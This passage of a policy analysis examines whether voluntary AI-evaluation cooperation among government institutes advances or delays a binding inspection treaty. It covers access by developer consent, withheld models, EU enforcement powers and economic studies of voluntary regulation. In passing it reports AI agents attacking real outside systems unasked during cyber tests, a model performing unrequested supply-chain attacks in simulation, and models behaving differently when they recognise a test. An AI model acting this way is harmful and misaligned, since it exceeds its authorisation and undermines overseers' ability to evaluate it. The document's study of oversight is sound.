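A law would make the center harder to abolish, since Congress would have to agree. But it would not oblige an administration to fill vacancies, choose a respected director or accept the center's advice. Congress created CISA by law in 2018, for example, yet the Trump administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center.

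UK AISI has lasted without a law of its own. Britain's previous government planned a bill that would have made it an "arm's length" body, according to eWeek, but it remains part of the science department. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would receive binding regulatory functions, and the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute has worked under three prime ministers and was still hiring in August 2026. Its leadership changed that year. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May, and by late November de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) had signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors.

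A body without a statute can keep trained staff for as long as political leaders want it to. Britain has managed this for three years, while the US center went from recruiting to a hiring freeze in nine months. A treaty with the United States and China could take much longer than three years to negotiate, and probably not every government during that time will value its evaluators. A statute would help, but a budget fixed for several years and a duty to publish might protect the staff's work better than a statute that only establishes the body.

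When an institute loses staff, their expertise may still be available elsewhere. Some of the American work may move to the NSA, which has strong technical staff. That would preserve skills for the United States, but a treaty might not be able to use them, because other countries would have good reason to distrust inspectors from an American spy agency. Former evaluators could return from private companies if an inspectorate paid enough, though it would have to deal with their conflicts of interest. For example, UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined.

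The Network offers some protection against the decline of any one institute, because its members keep shared methods in writing and several countries have practised using them. Australia took part in the 2025 exercises before it opened its own institute in 2026, so its officials started with some experience. Australia also learned from Britain directly when UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, visited its government leaders in 2025. It's hard to say how much the Network added to this. The Network also offers little protection for the testing of unreleased models, because membership gives no right to test them, as the Mythos case showed. If UK AISI declined as the US center has, the other members would still know how to run the tests but might not have access to any unreleased models.

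### Trusting a partner's work and trusting a rival

People often say that the Network builds trust between governments. They may mean confidence that a partner's technical staff are competent and report what they find, or confidence that a rival is obeying a rule. Joint exercises can build the first kind of confidence directly, but they can help with the second only by improving the tests.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that an ally is breaking a rule on AI and a 50% chance that a rival is. It has a test that catches 80% of breaches and never raises a false alarm. If both countries pass, the chance that the ally is cheating falls to about 2%, but the chance that the rival is cheating is still about 17%. To bring the rival's figure down to 2% as well, the test would have to catch about 98% of breaches. If the rival can interfere so that the test catches only 30%, a pass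 leaves a 41% chance that it is cheating.

The joint exercises may give governments good reason to believe a figure like the 80% when the tested party is honest. They do not reduce a government's initial suspicion, and they have not shown how far the figure would fall if that party cheated. Scholefield and colleagues are right that the British and American joint tests show public bodies can work together, but those tests involved two close allies and developers who had agreed to take part.

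Technical trust between Britain and the United States has held up. In July 2026, the month Fall resigned, UK AISI and the US center jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna quotes their finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. NIST posted the assessment on its website, so the pause on publishing was not complete. The two staffs could evidently still work together quickly while the American center was in trouble.

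The Kimi K3 test is the closest the two institutes have come to inspecting a rival's technology together, but it did not require them to trust China, because Moonshot had published the weights. The evaluators could report that the safeguards were weak, but they had no basis for finding that China had broken a promise, because no international rule limited what the model could do. They also learned nothing about models that Chinese companies keep private.

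### China's institutions and its talks with the United States

The Network's ten members are mostly American allies, and China has built its own institutions outside it. China's counterpart to the evaluator institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a single government laboratory. A foreign institute that wants to compare methods with China may therefore have to deal with several organisations, none of which can speak for the state as UK AISI can for Britain.

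China is also building an international organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China's foreign minister signed the agreement, and the UN secretary-general attended. None of the founders that Stan names individually belongs to the Network.

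The Shanghai organisation's members signed a treaty to create it, which puts it ahead of the Network in one respect, but such a treaty need not grant any power to inspect. China describes the organisation's purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance in AI, which falls far short of a duty to admit inspectors. The organisation could hinder verification by developing test methods that are incompatible with the Network's, which negotiators would then have to reconcile. Even if it develops no methods, it could help by giving China a convenient place to discuss those from elsewhere without joining a group that America's allies set up.

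The United States and China also talk directly. Washington has announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks included it.

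A channel for incidents could be useful well before any treaty. If a model escaped its developer's control and attacked computers abroad, each government could ask the other what had happened, and officials would get practice in judging whether the answers were true. But the dialogue has not yet produced a written rule that anyone could verify, and the two governments started it without the Network. Britain also has its own contact with China, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with both China and the United States.

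### Would cooperation among allies ever reach China?

Skeptics doubt that trust within the Network can spread to China, because much of that trust came from outside the Network. Britain and the United States have shared intelligence for generations, and neither would gain much by deceiving the other about a benchmark. When their institutes agree on a score, they add a little technical confidence to the strong political trust their governments already had, whereas China and the United States have little such trust.

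The US center's instructions also make it harder to build trust with China. In March, NIST (2026) listed goals for the center that include tracking strategic competition with China, protecting American AI from adversaries and shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI. The administration's AI plan also directs the center to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. These may be reasonable jobs for an American agency, but Chinese officials would find it hard to accept the same agency as a neutral judge of their country's compliance. They may also come to see any method it helped to write as a tool of American policy.

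Supporters can reply that a rival needs to trust only the procedure, not the people who wrote it. Chinese evaluators could apply the Network's published guidance to an open-weight model and see whether they get the same results. If they did, negotiators could start from a method that both sides had tried. Soviet and American scientists cooperated on some technical work during the Cold War, when their governments trusted each other very little.

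Komaitis gives a precedent from computer security. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, separate teams formed to handle incidents in their own countries and industries. In 1990 they created a forum, FIRST, to exchange information and coordinate across borders. Komaitis thinks AI evaluators could grow the same way, by building skills in many countries and then connecting them through common standards. The precedent supports the claim that a technical group can start small and spread its methods. It is weaker evidence about verification, because incident teams mostly defend themselves against the same attackers, while treaty inspectors would be checking on each other's governments.

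The reply also depends on which methods the members publish. China can already use the Network's general guidance and UK AISI's free testing tool, Inspect. The tests that matter most for a treaty are harder to share. UK AISI keeps much of its research private, and the June executive order lets the NSA director decide when to share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers. This secrecy has good reasons, since a detailed test for bioweapons skills could help someone build a bioweapon. But it means China can most easily adopt the methods for ordinary benchmarks, while the methods for the most dangerous abilities stay with a few allied governments.

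China would also have had no part in writing the methods, and governments tend to resist rules they did not help write. If a Chinese institute repeated one of the Network's exercises on the same open-weight models and published its scores, that would be an early sign that the supporters are right.

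## How testing by developer consent could become the norm

Evaluator institutes mostly need a developer's consent to test a closed model before release. Skeptics expect this to become the norm, so that after enough years a treaty giving inspectors a right of access would look extreme. The institutes have indeed come to depend on developers' help in ways that an inspectorate could not. But developers and the American government held models back several times in 2026, which made the arrangement look much less settled.

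### How an institute gets an unreleased model

The process starts with an agreement. The US center announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described the Anthropic and OpenAI deals as memorandums of understanding, which state the parties' intentions and usually create no enforceable duties. Britain started with only a promise that AI companies made to Rishi Sunak in 2023, and its testing before release is still voluntary.

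The developer then decides which model to offer and in what form. Developers usually train public models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block such requests. Testing a model with these safeguards shows how well they work but not what the model could do without them. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give the center versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This wording allows for a developer supplying only the public version.

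Testers can query such a version through an ordinary interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers. NIST did not mention weights or training records in its announcement, and UK AISI's researchers reportedly learn nothing about how companies train their top models.

The announcement doesn't set a minimum testing period either. A developer with a fixed launch date can offer testers whatever days remain, and if they have only a few, they are less likely to draw out a model's best performance. The announcement also doesn't settle who decides what the public may read. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and by May 2026 the center had finished more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. If a developer declines to take part, the institute can complain but has no legal remedy.

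The results can still be valuable. In 2026 several AI agents attacked real outside computers during cybersecurity tests, although the testers had asked them only to complete the test. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI checked whether it would do the same. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real target, and the testers ran the model with its cyber classifiers off. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it carried out attacks nobody had asked for, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

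This report, which UK AISI published on 28 September, is some evidence against the charge that an institute dependent on consent will be lenient with developers. OpenAI does not seem to have punished the institute for it. On 1 December UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers another set of tests with safeguards disabled and includes a newer model. However, the public could use GPT-6 Astra before it could read the institute's warning, and the institute had no power to change that.

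### Late, partial and refused access

UK AISI tested Mythos in April 2026, but Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, could only talk to Anthropic about how the model worked, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still withholding access. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

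ENISA gained access slowly. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to give the agency access. According to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an EU spokesman did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, which approved partners had been using since June. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

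UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September either. According to the Financial Times, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

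A likely explanation emerged later that month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. A senior official called this the policy for "every new frontier model", and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier, so either American testers had already finished testing it or the policy had exceptions.

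On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

These episodes show that British access needs the consent of both the developer and the developer's home government. The US government could interrupt that access with a request and restore it just as informally. In June, it had gone further by imposing temporary export restrictions that cut foreign users off from Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* suggests that American security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

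Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more of this, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. According to The Next Web, Washington could see the Network, a British-led group of institutes that depends on early access to American models, as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

### What changes when inspectors have a right of access

Mandated access differs from access by consent on almost every point, although the details depend on the law or treaty. The EU's AI Act gives European officials some rights over models, which puts it between the institutes' current position and the inspections a treaty might allow.

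| | Access by consent | The EU's AI Act | A treaty inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the model | The developer | The EU's AI Office | The inspectors |
| When testing happens | Often before release, if the developer agrees | After certain triggers; lawyers dispute whether the law reaches testing before release | Whenever the treaty allows, perhaps without notice |
| What testers receive | Whatever the developer offers | Interface access and source code, on request | Whatever the treaty lists, such as weights and training records |
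| Working assumption | The developer wants a good test | The developer's documents may not be enough | The developer or its government may be hiding something |
| After a refusal | No legal penalty | A possible fine | Consequences that the treaty sets |

Whether inspectors find a violation depends heavily on who picks the models to test. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of its models, two of which break a rule, and knows which ones. If the developer chooses five for testing, it will leave those two out. If inspectors choose five at random, they have about a 45% chance of picking at least one of the two, and with ten they have about a 76% chance. These figures assume that the inspectors know all 20 versions exist, so the right to choose helps little unless the developer declares its models honestly or inspectors have some way to find hidden ones.

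Inspectors who assume that a developer may be hiding something also have to run the test differently. UK AISI needed the classifiers turned off when it tested GPT-6 Astra. A partner has little reason to secretly leave a classifier running, but a developer that could lose the right to sell its model has a strong reason to do so, because the classifier would make the model look safer. Inspectors would have to examine the software around the model, or run the weights on computers they controlled. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this explains why newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

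Testing by consent has some advantages. A willing developer can explain odd results, fix a broken connection in an hour and give testers access weeks before a launch. A developer under compulsion might send every question to its lawyers. Inspectors with legal powers would probably get broader access but less help, so they would need more staff to do the same work.

### How consent could entrench itself

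Staff habits are one way that testing by developer consent could become the norm. Commerce Secretary Lutnick made the US center the AI industry's main point of contact in the government, so keeping companies willing to cooperate is part of its job. People who do this for years become good at negotiating access but get no practice at serving a demand, sealing evidence, interviewing a reluctant employee, or writing a finding that can survive a legal challenge. If a minister later asks them how a treaty should work, they may well recommend the methods they know.

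Test designs can create a stronger kind of dependence on the developer's cooperation. UK AISI's December report compares three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards disabled. If OpenAI supplied only the public version of its next model, the institute could not tell whether a lower score came from weaker skills or from the safeguards. It would lose both a good test of the new model and a comparison with all the earlier results. Each test of this kind makes the next one more useful, so the developer's cooperation becomes harder to give up.

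Confidentiality hides how well the system works. Newspapers revealed the September refusals, citing officials or other sources, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. Outsiders cannot count how often a developer has offered too little time or kept its safeguards on. Legislators can read the published tests but have no list of those that went badly or never took place, so testing by consent may look more reliable to them than it is.

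Finally, when a government proposes a stronger duty, a developer can argue that officials already see its models early, and that a legal right to see them would add lawyers and delay but no information. American policy offers some support for the worry that testing by consent will become the norm. In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking skills before release (Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, so he might have chosen a voluntary framework even if the center had never tested a model.

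Existing practice could also shape a binding law without preventing it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how California's law on advanced AI lets companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. An official working under such a law starts from tests that the company chose. The law is designed this way because the companies have much of the technical expertise, and they would have it with or without voluntary testing.

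Most of this entrenchment would come from agreements between one government and one developer. The Network did not create the norm of testing by consent, and it contributes less to entrenching it. Its guidance helps evaluators make good use of whatever access they have. The Network might be a poor place to challenge the norm, because it is unlikely to call for compulsory access to American models while one of its members has instructions to resist foreign regulation of them.

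### A member with legal powers

The European Union belongs to the Network, and its AI Office can demand access to models. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the broadly capable kind behind chatbots and agents. Christoph (2026) describes its powers in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under Article 91, the office can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if an official panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can then ask for access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it require the developer to change the model or withdraw it from the market. The European Commission puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's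 global annual turnover.

The office quickly began using these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also investigated OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations during the summer. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the office judged these insufficient and used its legal powers to send formal requests. The office does not appear to have carried out an Article 92 evaluation by early December, though insufficient answers to its requests could give it grounds for one.

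The EU's legal powers may not cover the models that matter most here. Lawyers cited in Constantin's article argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing inside a company. If they are right, the AI Office could demand access to a model on the European market but not to one that a developer is still preparing, the stage at which UK AISI often gets access by consent. An American export ban could also leave a company facing a European order to provide a model and an American order not to. A treaty that included the United States could resolve that conflict, but European law alone could not.

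A regulator's skill matters as well as its power. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites the group Pour Demain's recommendation that it grow to at least 160 staff by 2030. In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, the Cambridge researcher Harry Law suggests that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers. He contrasts UK AISI's "proven track record" with the AI Office, which was still "an unknown quantity". The office has since gained a lead scientific adviser for testing and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

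The European Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its first tool of choice, and expects to use the legal powers where dialogue is not enough. Skeptics may see their fear confirmed here because dialogue resembles consent, but developers know that the office can follow up with an order and a fine. The effect of this threat is hard to measure. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the powers began, and a Commission spokesman had said earlier that the EU would use them to secure access if needed. But Anthropic had reportedly agreed to let ENISA in by 1 June, and the American export restrictions may explain much of the delay.

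The Act also turns some voluntary testing practice into commitments that a regulator can check. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, whose signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards. Evaluators who act in good faith can normally publish within 30 business days. The Code lists the Network's guidance, where officially endorsed, among the sources that developers should use to identify risks. Under Article 93, the Commission can make a developer's voluntary commitments legally binding.

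The European case therefore disproves the strongest version of the skeptics' claim, that belonging to the Network is incompatible with mandated access. It is weaker evidence that a member without such powers will later acquire them, because the EU had already chosen binding rules when it joined. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, three months before the Network's launch.

### Testing Chinese models without asking

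The US center also tests models whose developers have not agreed to take part. It evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, and a year later it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. Because these models are open-weight, the evaluators can choose which to test, take as long as they like, retrain them to weaken their safeguards and publish without the developer's approval. This gives the evaluators most of what a treaty would give an inspector.

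This weakens the claim that institute staff know only how to work with a willing partner. They have some practice at examining a rival's product and publishing results its maker may dislike, but none at finding something a rival has concealed, since Moonshot and DeepSeek chose what to publish. They could also lose this opportunity, because a company that dislikes the attention can keep its next model closed.

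This work could lead to a different norm, in which American evaluators test American models with the developer's consent and Chinese models without it. The difference has an innocent cause, since the leading American models are mostly closed and many Chinese ones are open. But a treaty between the two countries would need the same procedure for both. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why American companies should keep a right to refuse testing, and those companies would have to accept inspectors they had not invited.

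### Whether there was an alternative

Supporters reply to skeptics that developer consent was the only way to get access. No law gave Britain or the United States a right to test unreleased models when their institutes opened in 2023 and early 2024. If UK AISI had waited for such a law, it would not have tested Mythos in April 2026 or GPT-6 Astra before its release. It would have been limited to open-weight models and products already on sale, and its staff would know much less about the models a treaty would most likely cover.

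This reply is a convincing defence of the institutes, because an official who turned down a useful test in the hope of provoking a law would have taken a large risk with public safety. It is a less convincing defence of governments, which could have accepted voluntary access while asking their parliaments for legal powers. It also weakens over time, because the shortage of legal powers was unavoidable in 2023 but is partly a choice by 2026.

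Refusals by developers may do more than any argument to stop testing by consent from becoming permanent. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a worrying precedent. Within weeks, the British government proposed powers over foreign AI companies, although the timing does not prove that the refusal caused the proposal. A developer that wants to avoid a legal duty would do better to grant access reliably, since ministers have little reason to require by law what they already receive.

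## Why a voluntary arrangement can delay a binding one

The same reasoning may apply to treaties, since governments with a working Network may feel less need for one. This is the skeptics' broadest argument, because a delay could occur even if the Network's methods were excellent and no developer ever refused a test. Economists and lawyers have studied similar effects for decades, mostly in environmental policy. Their work makes some delay plausible but gives little idea of how long it would last.

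### A simple illustration

Suppose that governments adopt a binding regime when b − K > v, where b is the value they expect from the regime, v is the value they see in the arrangement they already have, and K is the burden of building the regime. K includes money, years of research, the risk of exposing secrets and the political damage from a fight with AI companies.

The Network lowers K, because negotiators can start from tested methods and trained staff. It also raises v, because members become happier with the existing arrangement. It therefore brings a binding regime closer only if K falls by more than v rises. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

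| | b | K | v | b − K − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 10 | 6 | 3 | +1 |
| A network that mainly cuts costs | 10 | 4 | 4 | +2 |
| A network that mainly reassures | 10 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| The reassuring network after a crisis | 10 | 5 | 2 | +3 |

The reassuring network makes the binding regime less burdensome, raising its net benefit to governments from 4 to 5. But governments no longer want it, because they think the voluntary arrangement already gives them 6. If they are right, waiting is sensible. If the voluntary arrangement is really worth only 3, they are passing up a regime worth 5, and the network has left them worse off than they would have been without it.

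Governments could easily overrate a voluntary arrangement, partly because its failures mostly stay confidential. A few years without a serious accident also look like success, even when they are luck. If the chance of a serious AI accident were 5% a year, there would be an 86% chance of going three years without one, even if nobody tested anything. Part of v may also be political cover for ministers, which does not reduce the risk.

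A crisis can correct the mistake. Suppose that a model the institutes had tested causes serious harm, and v drops from 6 to 2. The margin rises to +3, and because the network has already cut K to 5, governments can act more easily than if they had started from nothing. Without the network, however, the margin was already +1, so governments would have had the regime before the crisis and might have prevented it. With the network, governments might also wait a long time for a crisis to change their minds. If one has a 10% chance each year, the average wait is ten years.

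The table holds b constant, but the institutes' tests can raise it by showing how dangerous models are. UK AISI's report that GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks nobody had asked for may have raised it. If b rose to 12, even the reassuring network would have a margin of +1. But officials who expect better methods to lower K by another 2 within two years have a reason to delay a binding arrangement, and they may have the same reason again two years later.

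A treaty also needs several governments to have a positive margin at the same time. The Network can raise v in Washington without lowering K much in Beijing, because China can use the published methods but does not take part in the exercises.

### Companies that want to avoid a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a version of this effect among companies. Consumers who want a law must organise and lobby for it, which is costly. Firms can prevent the campaign by restraining themselves just enough that it is no longer worth the cost to consumers.

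Suppose a law on pollution would be worth 10 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 4, for a net gain of 6. If firms voluntarily provide cleaner air worth 7, a law would add only 3, which is less than the cost of campaigning, so consumers don't campaign. The firms avoid a stricter rule, and consumers get 7 instead of 6. Preventing a law can therefore benefit both sides, and *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which nobody loses once the cost of campaigning is included.

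However, the consumers in this example know what the voluntary measures are worth. If they believe the measures are worth 7 when they are really worth 4, they will not campaign, even though campaigning would have left them better off. Consumers can at least measure pollution, whereas hardly anyone outside the AI companies and the institutes can judge whether a voluntary test made a model safer. The conditions for a harmless delay are therefore harder to meet for AI.

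Maxwell and colleagues also looked at data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was. They found that firms cut their releases when membership rose. This is good evidence that a threat of regulation leads companies to restrain themselves, but weaker evidence that their restraint then prevents regulation, which is what matters for the postponement effect.

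The threat can also come from a legislature. Segerson and Miceli modelled agreements that polluters join because they expect a law if they refuse, in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and examined whether such agreements help or harm the environment, in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). The answer depends on how likely the law is. By a rough calculation, a company that sees a 30% chance of a law that would cost it €100 million should accept voluntary measures that cost up to €30 million. If the chance falls to 5%, it should accept only up to €5 million.

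A voluntary agreement can therefore weaken itself by reassuring legislators, because companies have less reason to comply once the threat of legislation fades. By the same reasoning, the British government's proposal for powers over foreign AI companies might improve voluntary access even before Parliament votes on it.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models regulators, activists and firms over time. It finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. This could happen because a regulator that expects a company to act holds off to save itself the work, while the company waits to see whether the regulator is serious.

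Some governments also seem to have dropped binding plans in practice. According to Böhringer and Rutherford, voluntary agreements led several members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, to suspend plans for carbon taxes and other regulation. But they add that many of these governments were reluctant to regulate because they feared it would hurt production and jobs. That reluctance may explain both the agreements and the lack of taxes.

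Lyon (2000) considers this possibility in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. In these agreements, a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Earlier research had treated them as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. In Lyon's model, they can instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made a tax impossible.

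In the illustration, b might be 8, K 6 and v 3, which gives a margin of −1 before any network exists. A network that cuts K to 5.5 and raises v to 4 lowers the margin to −1.5, but there is no law either way because the margin was already negative. An observer would see a voluntary scheme and no law, and might wrongly blame the scheme. This could well describe the United States under President Trump.

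### Soft law as a step or a rival

International lawyers discuss the same problem in terms of hard and soft law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, take their definitions from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who compare agreements by how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they give a third party to interpret and apply them. Hard law rates high on all three, while soft law is weaker on at least one.

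The Network's founding text was weak on precision, obligation and outside authority. The Network's 2026 guidance is much more precise about settings and scoring, but it is no more binding and gives no outside body any authority. Precision is probably the easiest of the three for a technical group to provide, since engineers can write a clearer procedure without asking their governments to give anything up.

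Supporters can find encouragement in Abbott and Snidal, who describe several ways cooperation can deepen. States may sign a general framework and add detail later, begin with a small group and admit more members, or start with a non-binding text that later becomes binding. The Network could grow in the last two ways. They also expect states to prefer hard law when cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would be tempting and harmful. A treaty between rivals on dangerous AI fits this description well.

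But they also write, in a passage that Shaffer and Pollack quote, that soft law is often preferable in itself, though states sometimes design it as "a way station to harder legalization". It is easier to negotiate, intrudes less on sovereignty and lets governments adjust as they learn. These advantages are especially large in AI, where a test can be out of date within months. A government could sincerely support the Network for these reasons and never want a treaty.

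Shaffer and Pollack add that states can also use soft law against hard law. They think many scholars miss this by picturing cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from keeping an agreement but each is tempted to cheat. Monitoring and penalties solve most of that problem, but in practice states also disagree about the terms. For instance, a limit on the computing power used in training would most disadvantage the country with the most chips, and better inspection would not lessen that country's objection to the limit.

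Shaffer and Pollack expect hard and soft law to build on each other when powerful states broadly agree on terms. When those states disagree, each tends to promote rules in the forum that suits it, and some use new soft law to undermine existing hard law. Their main example is the US-EU dispute over genetically modified food. *Hard versus Soft Law in International Security* (2011) makes a similar argument about security, which is closer to the subject of an AI treaty.

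On this theory, the Network is more likely to lead to a treaty if the United States, China and the EU come to want similar rules. If they do not, an American government could present the Network's guidance as the reasonable international standard and the EU's AI Act as excessive, while China could promote different guidance through its organisation in Shanghai. This rivalry would be deliberate, unlike the postponement effect, which can occur without bad intentions.

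### Experiments with an easier option

Six experiments published in 2019 tested whether people become less willing to support a costly policy when a mild one is available. Participants imagined that they were policymakers. They read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a mild "nudge" that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. Some could adopt the tax or do nothing. Others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

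In an experiment with 201 people, 70% supported a carbon tax when it was the only option and 55% when an energy nudge was also available, even though they could have chosen both. A repeat with 800 people produced smaller drops of about 8 percentage points, which might have been due to chance. A version with 802 people produced a larger drop, from 45% to 26%. In that version, support for the tax did not fall when the nudge was about pensions instead of energy, so people were not just avoiding a second policy of any kind.

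In a larger experiment, 61% of people supported the carbon tax if they considered it first, but only 43% did if they had already decided on the nudge. Support for higher social security contributions fell from 59% to 41% when people considered a pension nudge first. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. Similarly, governments set up voluntary AI testing before most of them considered a binding regime.

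Professional training did not remove the effect. The researchers put the same questions to 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy. Support for the carbon tax was 76% when they saw the tax first and 59% when they saw the nudge first. For the pension policies, support fell from 64% to 54%, though the statistical evidence for that drop is weaker.

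Participants generally thought that the nudge would work at least as well as the tax, although it would do much less. They overrated the easy option, as governments with too high a v would. In the last experiment, seeing the nudge first cut support for the tax from 70% to 60%, but when the researchers also explained how little the nudge would achieve, support was 72%. The explanation did not noticeably reduce support for the nudge. False beliefs cannot fully explain the effect, though, because the nudge also reduced support for the tax among people who knew that the tax was more effective.

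In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found that promises by companies had a similar effect. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict environmental regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part. The officials are the most relevant group here because they would advise ministers on a treaty.

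But two other studies from 2019 found that public support for legislation can increase after companies announce voluntary changes to their practices, depending on people's political views. The announcements may draw attention to a problem or show that a solution is practical. The institutes' tests could do both, so the experiments do not justify assuming that a voluntary scheme always reduces demand for binding rules.

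### The European carmakers' promise

The European Union used a voluntary agreement to limit car emissions before it replaced that agreement with a law. The European Commission's 1995 strategy for cutting carbon dioxide emissions from new cars relied on voluntary commitments from the industry, better information for buyers and tax incentives. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to cut average emissions from new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the Japanese and Korean associations promised to do the same by 2009.

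According to DieselNet's reference page *EU*, the European promise applied to the members' cars as a group. A company that made little effort could therefore hope that its competitors would make up the difference. The agreement also set an interim target of 165 to 170 grams by 2003, down from an average of 186 grams in 1995. This required the industry to cut only about 2 to 3 grams a year until 2003, but 5 to 6 grams a year after that.

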